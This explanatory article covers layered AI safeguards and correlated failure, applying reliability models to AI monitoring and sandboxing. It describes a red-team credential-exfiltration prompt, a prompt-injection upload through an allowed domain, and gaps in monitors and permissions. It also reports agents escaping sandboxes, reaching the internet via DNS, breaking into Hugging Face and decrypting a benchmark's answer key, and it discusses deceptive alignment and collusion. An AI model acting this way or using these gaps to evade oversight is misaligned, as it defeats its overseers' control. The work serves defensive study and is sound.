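# Layered independent safeguards for AI systems and how cost pressure weakens them

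## What are layered safeguards, and which layers does an AI system have?

Layered safeguards are separate measures against the same harm. Each can prevent, detect or limit the harm on its own, so one can fail without causing an accident. Engineers call this defense in depth. AI companies now use the term for their own protections, which range from how they train a model to how they isolate the computer it runs on. They need several because AI agents (models that run commands, edit files and call other software with little supervision) can do damage quickly, and no single measure works every time.

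### Where the idea comes from

Defense in depth took its best-developed form in nuclear engineering. In a typical power reactor, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel and its piping enclose the tubes, and a containment building encloses the vessel. Radioactive material has to get through all of these to reach the public. Operators add further layers by trying first to prevent damage to the core, then to keep the containment intact, then to limit the consequences of a release. American fire rules from 1980 take the same approach, requiring plants to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start, and to ensure that a fire not put out in time cannot block a safe shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants the layers to be independent as well as numerous, and its guidance on modifying a plant includes a check for new ways several barriers could fail at once.

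The best-known picture of layered safeguards is the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason, of the University of Manchester, introduced around 1990. Each defense is a slice with holes that keep changing in size and position. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up and open what Reason called "a trajectory of accident opportunity". Some holes are active failures, such as a pilot's navigation error. Others are latent and can go unnoticed for months, such as two drugs in similar packaging on neighboring pharmacy shelves. Critics say people apply the model too broadly. The model alone also provides no way to calculate how likely the holes are to line up.

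Safeguards are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. For example, a burglar who copies the front-door key still has to open a safe with a combination lock. A common-cause failure is a single event or defect that disables several safeguards together, such as a fire that burns through the power cables of both a pump and its backup. Independent layers multiply each other's protection, but common causes take away much of that gain. The safety tax is the extra money, computing or time a safeguard requires, or the performance it sacrifices, compared with going without it. For a programmer who must approve each of an agent's commands, the tax is the repeated interruptions.

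### The layers, followed through one leak

*How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an internal exercise from February 2026 that shows how the layers of an AI system fit together. A researcher playing the attacker emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup instructions, but one step was to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. The researcher's team ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials 24 times.

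The model's training is the first layer of protection against an act like this. Data filtering keeps bad examples out of the material a model learns from, and alignment training rewards the model for acting as its developer intends. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls this the first line of defense in guidelines from September 2026. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They recommend that AI agents and human reviewers clean the training tasks, and that automated graders penalize a model for exploiting flaws in its test environment. Training makes harmful acts less likely wherever the model is used, but OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that developers cannot test a model in every possible environment, and that a model may behave better or worse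 when it recognizes a test. In the February exercise, training failed almost every time because the instruction came from the user, whom the model is supposed to help. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have run the same script.

The next layer is classifiers, models that sort text or activity into allowed and suspect. An input classifier checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI*, OpenAI can block the response, send the request to a safer model or bring in a specialist team when something looks like preparation for a cyberattack. Anthropic can also run classifiers over whatever an agent's tools return, because attackers hide instructions in web pages and code repositories, which is called prompt injection. Anthropic accepts the delay this adds because, once poisoned text has steered an agent into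 sending data out, the log records only a successful, authorized request. Classifiers look for signs of harm in the content, and there were hardly any in this case because the user had typed the instruction and it looked like work.

Monitors cover a longer stretch of behavior. They examine an agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning text that a model produces before it acts. OpenAI described its internal monitors on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the first stage consists of activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI tunes them to flag generously and also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear. A second model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating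 agent reconstructs the events. OpenAI's most advanced training runs and its staff's coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI's *OpenAI* describes a fourth stage for sensitive work, in which an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before it alerts a person. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade because a check that uses little compute determines what the more compute-intensive checks examine.

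A monitor might do better than a classifier on the February leak, since reading a credentials file and posting it in encoded form to an unknown server is an odd sequence whatever the prompt said. But the alert could come too late. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says OpenAI's system should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and a small file leaves a computer in less than a second. Monitors also depend on what a model reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) points out that a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. Finally, a monitor has to be running. According to Diario TI, the July 2026 episode in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face began in evaluations where the company had not switched on its misalignment monitors.

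Permissions limit what the agent may do without asking. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed the user's approval to write files, run commands or use the network. Under that rule the agent can read the credentials without asking but needs approval to send them. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of such requests and paid less attention the more of them they saw. An employee who has just pasted in the prompt has little reason to say no. Anthropic later added an automatic mode in which a classifier decides instead. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which an agent oversteps its task. Permission checks can also start too late. Outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had consented to anything. In the most direct case, a settings file in a downloaded project triggered the attacker's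 commands at startup, before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder.

A sandbox is a closed computing environment that limits what the agent's code can reach. In this case, it stops the leak by keeping the credentials folder out of reach with a file system boundary and blocking the upload with a network rule, regardless of what anyone intended. Anthropic considers this the only defense that holds in the case. A person may still be able to approve a blocked connection. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code explains that the operating system blocks a connection to an unapproved domain, and the user is then notified and can deny it, allow it once or allow it permanently.

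A sandbox can let data out through a connection it permits. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran its code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could carry hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by adding a second filter inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. The virtual machine's isolation also weakened another layer, because the security software that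 corporate customers use to monitor their computers could not see inside it.

If data does get out, people have to respond, and they can be slower than the monitors that alert them. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in a supposedly offline training run reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. According to the Japanese report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), monitors caught the behavior within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the central off switch that OpenAI has since introduced for its research systems. Every research job has an ID. Before the model produces output, the software that runs it checks with a service called Control Room whether the job may continue, and a stop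 order takes effect within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself goes down, all requests fail. These measures cannot retrieve a stolen file. In the credentials case, the useful response is for somebody to notice the theft and cancel the keys before the thief uses them.

Access rules govern who may use a model and how much of it. They are the first layer a malicious user meets, but a leaking agent may meet them last or not at all. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to vetted professionals, and that after a release it searches for abusive users by combining evidence across accounts. The weak point of access rules is a legitimate account controlled by an attacker. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) mentions attackers who stole business customers' credentials, and describes such cases as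 difficult to detect without being able to monitor traffic.

### Misuse by people and misbehavior by the model

A company can have all of these layers and still have little protection against some threats, because few of the layers work against every kind. Anthropic sorts the risks into three categories by where they start. In user misuse, a person directs the agent to do harm, out of malice or carelessness. In model misbehavior, the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task, and have worked out which benchmark they were taking to decrypt its answer key. The third category is attacks by outsiders through the agent's tools, files or network connection.

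A model's training provides one layer of protection against malicious users, because the model can refuse their requests. If the model itself misbehaves, that layer has already failed, and the others must hold against a system that may be good at finding gaps. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. Vetting customers doesn't prevent this, and neither does a classifier that looks for dangerous requests, because the user made no such request. Chain-of-thought monitoring has the opposite weakness, since it can expose a model that plans to cheat but may find nothing wrong with a model that sincerely believes a lying user.

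The February leak falls between the categories because the user meant no harm, the model followed instructions, and the attacker touched neither the tools nor the network. Limits on the environment have the advantage of working the same way whichever category a failure belongs to. For example, credentials that are never put in the sandbox can't leak from it, whether the user, the model or an attacker is at fault.

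### How two companies arrange their layers

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 groups the company's protections into four layers: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with response. The importance of each layer changes over a model's life, and a model needs to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxing and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that a model at this stage may not have finished its safety and alignment training. Training therefore runs without live internet access, inside three nested boundaries: a sandbox that restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine around the workload, and a network perimeter around the whole computing cluster. To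 test these boundaries, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out.

In the second stage, employees use the model for real work. It can now reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so safety depends less on the sandbox and more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. 日本時事新聞 reports that before this stage OpenAI tests whether the model circumvents restrictions, runs it through replays of past sessions with Codex, the company's coding agent, and installs the same classifiers against cyber and biological misuse that the public version will have. After public release, strangers can use the model, and some of them are hostile. For that stage OpenAI adds further safety evaluations, outside testers for the most capable models, and investigations of suspicious users after the fact.

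OpenAI relies much more on the layer it trusts least in research at the next stage, when the model can access the company's own systems. The tests between the two stages are supposed to justify this shift, but OpenAI says such tests cannot be exhaustive, so it keeps monitoring all internal use that involves tools.

Anthropic groups safeguards into three layers, which defend the environment the agent runs in, the model, and the outside content the agent reads. Training, system prompts (standing instructions from the developer), classifiers and probes belong to the model layer because they shape what an agent tends to do without limiting what it could do. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5 or 6% when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts. The company's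 rule is to build the environment's boundaries before steering the model. OpenAI counts alignment and blocking safeguards as two layers where Anthropic has one, so the number of layers is a poor measure of how well protected a system is.

The strength of the boundary Anthropic builds depends on the user. Code that Claude runs in the chat product executes in a temporary container on the company's servers, away from the user's files. Claude Code runs on a programmer's own machine in a lighter sandbox, because Anthropic assumes a programmer can judge whether a command is safe. Office workers often cannot, so Cowork uses a virtual machine. The standard isolation software held up across all three products, but the network filter Anthropic had written itself failed.

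Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms. Only the two that operate outside the core of the machine's own operating system would still work if an agent gained full administrator rights inside the machine.

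## How much protection do several layers give, and what does dependence do to it?

The protection from any set of layers, including Cowork's six isolation mechanisms, depends on how often the layers fail together. Engineers have tried to calculate this since the 1970s.

### Layers that fail independently

Suppose a safeguard misses one harmful act in ten. A second safeguard behind it also misses one in ten, and its misses have nothing to do with those of the first. Of 10,000 harmful acts, 1,000 get past the first layer and 100 get past both. A third layer lets ten through, and a fourth lets one through. Four layers that each fail 10% of the time therefore all fail together once in 10,000. In general, independent layers with failure rates p₁, p₂ and so on all fail with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or pⁿ if the rates are equal. This is the product rule. (The 10% is an invented figure, as are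 the other numbers in the illustrations below.)

Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards makes layering look attractive, because a safeguard that fails 10% of the time is much easier to build than one that fails once in 10,000. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an example with ten alignment techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion if they are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add no protection.

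The product rule also assumes that every layer examines every case, which isn't true of a cascade like OpenAI's monitors, and that one working layer is enough to stop the harm. Some redundant systems take a majority vote instead. Three voting computers that each fail 10% of the time give a wrong or missing answer when at least two fail, which happens 2.8% of the time even if their failures are independent.

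### Failures with a common cause

Real components are rarely independent, since even a pump and its backup may share a design flaw or a maintenance crew. The nuclear industry did much of the early work on this problem. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the first guideline on modeling it came from an American reactor safety study in 1975. That same year, the engineer K. N. Fleming proposed the beta-factor model, which became the standard simple method.

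The model divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable all the layers at once, and the rest come from causes that affect one layer only. If each layer fails with probability p, a common cause disables everything with probability βp. Without a common cause, all n layers have to fail separately, which has probability ((1−β)p)ⁿ. The chance that every layer fails is therefore about

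βp + ((1−β)p)ⁿ

With four layers, p = 10% and β = 0.1 (one failure in ten has a common cause), the first term is 1% and the second is less than 0.01%. The layers therefore fail together about 1% of the time, a hundred times as often as the product rule predicts. A fifth layer only lowers the figure from 1.007% to 1.001%. Adding more layers can't bring it below 1%, but halving β roughly halves it.

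*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data that put β between 0.07 and 0.4. At those values, four layers like those above would fail together 0.7% to 4% of the time. The paper also cites a calculation for a system that needs two of its three components to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. Each component could fail 1.8% of the time if failures were independent, but has to fail less than about 0.5% of the time once realistic common causes are included.

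Littlewood questions whether β stays constant when components improve. Work to make each component more reliable might remove shared faults at the same rate as other faults, or it might miss them because they are a different kind of fault. He found little hard evidence either way. Suppose engineers halve each layer's failure rate from 10% to 5% without touching the common causes. Those causes still disable every layer 1% of the time, so β doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Tests of individual layers would then show a large improvement even though the four layers together are almost no safer than before.

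### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can fail together even without a shared event like a fire, because some cases are difficult for all of them, even if their builders never spoke to each other. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked this out at NASA for N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program from the same specification and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Programs fail when an input triggers a mistake in the design, rather than by wearing out as pumps do. An exact copy contains the same mistake, but proponents of the method hoped that separate teams would make different ones.

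Eckhardt and Lee give each input x a difficulty θ(x). This is the proportion of programs that would get x wrong, out of all the programs that teams might write for the task. If the teams really work separately, two randomly chosen programs both fail on a particular input with probability θ(x)², which is the product rule again. But users supply a mixture of easy and hard inputs, so the overall rate is the average of θ(x)² over that mixture. The average of a square is larger than the square of the average unless the quantity never varies. The result is

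P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate of one program and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications.

They compare this to tossing two similar coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails 26% of the time, slightly more than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent, although neither coin affects the other.

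For safeguards that usually work, the gap can be far larger. Suppose 5% of harmful acts are hard to catch and get past any given layer 90% of the time. If each layer's average failure rate is still 10%, it must miss about 5.8% of the other acts. Two layers then both miss about 4.4% of all harmful acts, made up of 4.05% that are hard (5% × 0.9²) and about 0.3% that are not. Four layers all miss about 3.3%, nearly all of them hard cases. It would take 59 such layers to match the failure rate of four independent layers, which is one in 10,000.

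Chance that every layer fails, if each fails 10% of the time on average (illustration):

| Layers | Independent | One failure in ten has a common cause | 5% of cases are hard for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.007% | 3.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% | 3.0% |

The two models are closely related. If 1% of acts were certain to get past every layer, the hard-case calculation would give almost the same results as the beta-factor column.

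In the hard-case example, a developer who judged layers by their average failure rate could easily improve the wrong thing. Halving each layer's misses on ordinary acts would lower its average failure rate from 10% to about 7.3%, but all four layers would still fail together 3.3% of the time. Reducing each layer's misses on hard acts from 90% to 80% would lower the average only to 9.5%, but it would cut joint failures to about 2%.

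Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies, so they invented distributions too. In one of them, a single program fails on two inputs in 10,000, and about 99% of inputs cause no trouble for any program. Five versions with a majority vote fail about a hundred times less often than one. If the versions failed independently, they would fail more than 100,000 times less often, and five would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion. Under this distribution, it takes 17.

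They also found that extra versions can make a system less reliable. If most programmers would get a certain input wrong, adding versions to the vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win, and in one of their examples seven versions did better than any larger number. This problem comes from voting. When any single layer can stop the harm, adding another can't increase the joint failure rate unless it interferes with the others, as Cowork's virtual machine did when it hid the agent from customers' security software.

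### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. By then, Airbus was already using two different programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310. For the experiment, students wrote nine versions of the same program at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California at Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another.

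Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They gave each program a different set of tests, because using the same set would have filtered out shared mistakes. Then they ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a well-tested reference program. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 inputs with shared failures, given each program's individual failure rate. That is a tenth of the actual number. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

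About half of the faults turned up in more than one program. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on all 37 of those inputs. Four programmers made a different mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding, but this made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

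Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it had measured students' work on a small class project, with too little testing and no proper development method, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They cited their own study of six programs in six languages, in which the team removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among them.

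About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics should have counted how often programs failed on the same input, since this is what defeats a voting system. In their data, even faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs had caused such failures. They could find no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ. They also defended the quality of their own programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the earlier experiment may have used unusually difficult inputs.

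The reply's best evidence is a later experiment by a NASA-led team that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The team collected 20 programs from four universities, developed with a method similar to UCLA's, and also found that the failures weren't independent. This makes it hard to blame the 1986 result on careless students. But all of these experiments used students and small programs, so they don't show how strongly the failures of large professional programs depend on each other. Knight and Leveson claimed their result only for the problem they had tested.

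Voting helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, although people often cite the experiment as a reason not to use several versions. Systems of three programs failed on 0.004% of inputs on average, about 17 times less often than single programs. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.0001%, several hundred times lower than for single programs. Luck also mattered a lot. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

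The other objection to N-version programming was always its cost, since three versions take roughly three times as much programming. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with many versions again now that language models write programs cheaply.

### Making the layers differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, any differences between versions arise by chance, because all the teams choose from the same range of methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989) asked what happens if a manager forces them to work differently, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θ_A(x) or θ_B(x), and the formula becomes

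P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. It is zero if the two difficulties are unrelated, and the product rule then holds. It is negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B, and the two versions then fail together less often than independent versions would.

In the earlier illustration, the same 5% of acts were hard for both layers, and the two layers failed together 4.4% of the time. If only half of each layer's hard acts were also hard for the other, they would fail together 2.6% of the time. If none were, the figure would be 0.8%, which is better than the 1% for independent layers. Each layer fails 10% of the time in all three cases, so testing the layers separately would not reveal which case applies.

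This model suits AI safeguards better than Eckhardt and Lee's when the layers work on different principles, as a sandbox and a classifier do. Two monitors built from the same language model are closer to Eckhardt and Lee's case. A difference in method helps only if it changes which cases are hard. Littlewood thinks the covariance is unlikely to be negative in practice, so independence is usually the best one can hope for. But he also shows that, other things being equal, Eckhardt and Lee's case is the worst, and requiring different methods can only improve on it.

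Testing can undo some of this benefit. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. For instance, if two teams debug their programs on the same test cases, both will fix the mistakes those cases expose but may keep the mistakes those cases miss.

### The failure rate that has to be measured

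All of these calculations come down to the conditional failure rate, which is how often one layer fails on the cases where another has already failed. For four layers, the exact formula is

P(all fail) = P(1 fails) × P(2 fails, given 1 failed) × P(3 fails, given 1 and 2 failed) × P(4 fails, given 1, 2 and 3 failed)

If layers are independent and each fails 10% of the time, each one misses 10% of the harmful acts that get past the layers before it. In the hard-case illustration, the four layers miss 10%, 44%, 84% and 90% of the acts that reach them, because an act that has got past more layers is more likely to be a hard one. The fourth layer would stop 90% of harmful acts if tested by itself, but it stops only about 10% of those that get past the other three.

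Knight and Leveson published enough data to calculate some conditional failure rates. Program 20, from Irvine, failed on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs, but it failed on all 323 inputs where program 8, from Virginia, failed, so it would have been useless as a backup for program 8. In the other direction, program 8 failed on only 35% of the inputs where program 20 failed. Program 24 failed on 260 inputs but never at the same time as program 8, so it would have been a perfect backup for program 8 in this experiment. A buyer could not have worked out which backup to choose from the programs' individual failure rates.

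Knowing how the layers were built also isn't enough to predict whether they will fail together, since even two copies of the same software often don't. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem's fault-tolerant computers, where running two loosely linked copies prevented 82% of software failures from bringing the system down. Many of the failures occurred only when a machine was in a particular state, and the other machine was usually in a different one.

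To measure a conditional rate, a tester collects cases that got past the first layer and tries the second layer on them. Detecting a large dependence does not take many tests. If the first layer misses 10% of harmful acts, 1,000 harmful test acts will produce about 100 misses, which is plenty to distinguish a 10% failure rate in the second layer from a 44% one.

Proving that the dependence is very small takes far more work. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure before you can be 99% confident that it fails at most once in 1,000. To show this for the second layer on harmful acts that the first layer misses, a tester needs 4,600 such misses. Collecting them takes about 46,000 attempts if the first layer misses 10% of harmful acts, and 4.6 million if it misses one in 1,000, so dependence is harder to check when the first layer is better.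 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to accept it as an axiom.

A measured failure rate also holds only for the mix of cases in the test. If 10% of real harmful acts were hard, instead of the 5% in the illustration, each layer's failure rate would rise from 10% to about 14%, but the rate at which all four fail together would double to 6.6%.

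## Do the safeguards on AI systems fail independently?

As far as researchers have measured, the safeguards on AI systems mostly do not fail independently. Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, and many safeguards are language models or depend on one. Safeguards that work on different principles probably share fewer failures, but there is much less data on them.

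### Seven alignment techniques and what could defeat them

Dung and Mai, whose ten-technique example appears above, also tried to work out which alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. Their paper compares seven techniques against seven failure modes, meaning conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They released it in October 2025, and it appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

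Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards answers that human raters prefer. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the raters with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor's labels to train a stronger model, which can outperform its supervisor.

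Debate, representation engineering, Scientist AI and iterated amplification differ more from current practice. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In representation engineering, researchers find the activity inside a model associated with a concept such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken that activity. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into pieces for weaker models, trains a stronger model on the combined result, and repeats the process.

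The first failure mode is that developers won't accept the safety tax. The second is that AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. The third is deceptive alignment, in which a model learns early on to fake good behavior during training. The fourth is collusion, in which several models work together against their overseers. The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training causes broad misbehavior. For example, when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models became harmful in unrelated conversations. The sixth is that checking a task is not much easier than doing it, and the seventh is that good behavior in training generalizes badly to new situations.

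Would the condition defeat the technique? (Dung and Mai's judgments)

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Checking is hard | Bad generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
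| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Dung and Mai filled in the table by argument. They think RLHF breaks down at very high capabilities because raters can't reward true statements over false ones if they can't tell which is which. RLHF isn't vulnerable to collusion between models, since only people give the feedback. In RLAIF, the model in training and the model grading it could collude. The grades may also become worthless if a new model is far more capable than its grader, and weak-to-strong training has the same problem. Debate depends on a human judge, who might be no more able to follow two superhuman debaters than a gorilla is to follow a debate between humans. Scientist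 AI avoids deceptive alignment because it has no goals to hide, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models, so companies have little reason to build it. Iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task, which is expensive.

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have a low safety tax and share five of the seven failure modes. According to the table, adding the other two to RLHF doesn't protect against any further failure modes. The techniques with a high safety tax, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, have far fewer failure modes. Representation engineering fits this pattern less well. Dung and Mai describe it as low-cost with only two failure modes, although their summary groups it with techniques that have a moderate safety tax. The failures shared by the first three techniques may therefore have less to do with cost than with the fact that all three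 start from a pretrained model, which developers then adjust through feedback.

Dung and Mai propose debate and representation engineering as a complementary pair. Debate could expose a deceptive model, since mathematical results show that honest debaters can win under idealized assumptions. Representation engineering compensates for most of debate's weaknesses because it needs neither a judge nor a second model and acts directly on the internal features linked to emergent misalignment. Both remain vulnerable to bad generalization. For instance, a model trained with representation engineering might learn to deceive more skillfully instead of learning not to deceive. Dung and Mai knew of no leading system trained with debate, so it is unclear whether the pair works in practice.

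The table has other limits, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It contains no probabilities, so it shows which techniques could fail in the same way but not how often they would. It also disagrees with the text in places. For example, in the table iterated amplification is not subject to deception or collusion, but Dung and Mai write that models working on different subtasks may be prone to both. The safety tax is an odd entry in the list because it stops developers from using a technique, rather than making one already in use fail. The analysis covers only training and design, and leaves out monitoring and containment, which Dung and Mai consider promising additions because they work so differently.

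### Language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have better evidence on how today's models fail, because they can test the models on questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

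Shared origins explain part of this. In the set of 349 models, two models from the same company agreed on their errors 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same architecture 7.6 points more often. Accuracy also mattered in the set of 71, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often, while two from the same company agreed 2.2 points more often. A developer who buys a monitor from a competitor may therefore get less independence than expected, especially if both models are accurate.

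For safeguards, the conditional failure rate, or how often one fails when another has failed, matters more than how often models choose the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, provides the data to estimate it. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, such as whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models were wrong 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. This implies that when one model was wrong, another was wrong about 59% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

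Kohli converts the average correlation φ into a number of effective votes, n / (1 + (n−1)φ) for n judges. Nine judges amount to 2.2 effective votes, and no number of similar judges could provide more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges would have reached 94%. The best single judge did as well as the panel. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same kinds of tasks and got only about two effective votes.

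Kohli tested whether this was Eckhardt and Lee's effect, in which some cases are hard for everyone, by sorting the items by how much the human annotators disagreed. Human disagreement explained only 7% of the shortfall on the main set, or 13.5% with finer sorting. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could still hold, because their model depends on how hard an item is for the judges themselves, and language models may struggle with items that people find easy.

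Majority votes also understate what several safeguards can do together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, which is the relevant figure when any one monitor can block an action. With that rule, the monitors' false positives also add up.

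Many safeguards use one model to judge another, so it matters whether judges are lenient towards models like themselves. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. They measured similarity as the overlap between two models' mistakes beyond what would be expected by chance given their accuracy. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

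Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These findings are correlations. To establish the cause, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that reliably.

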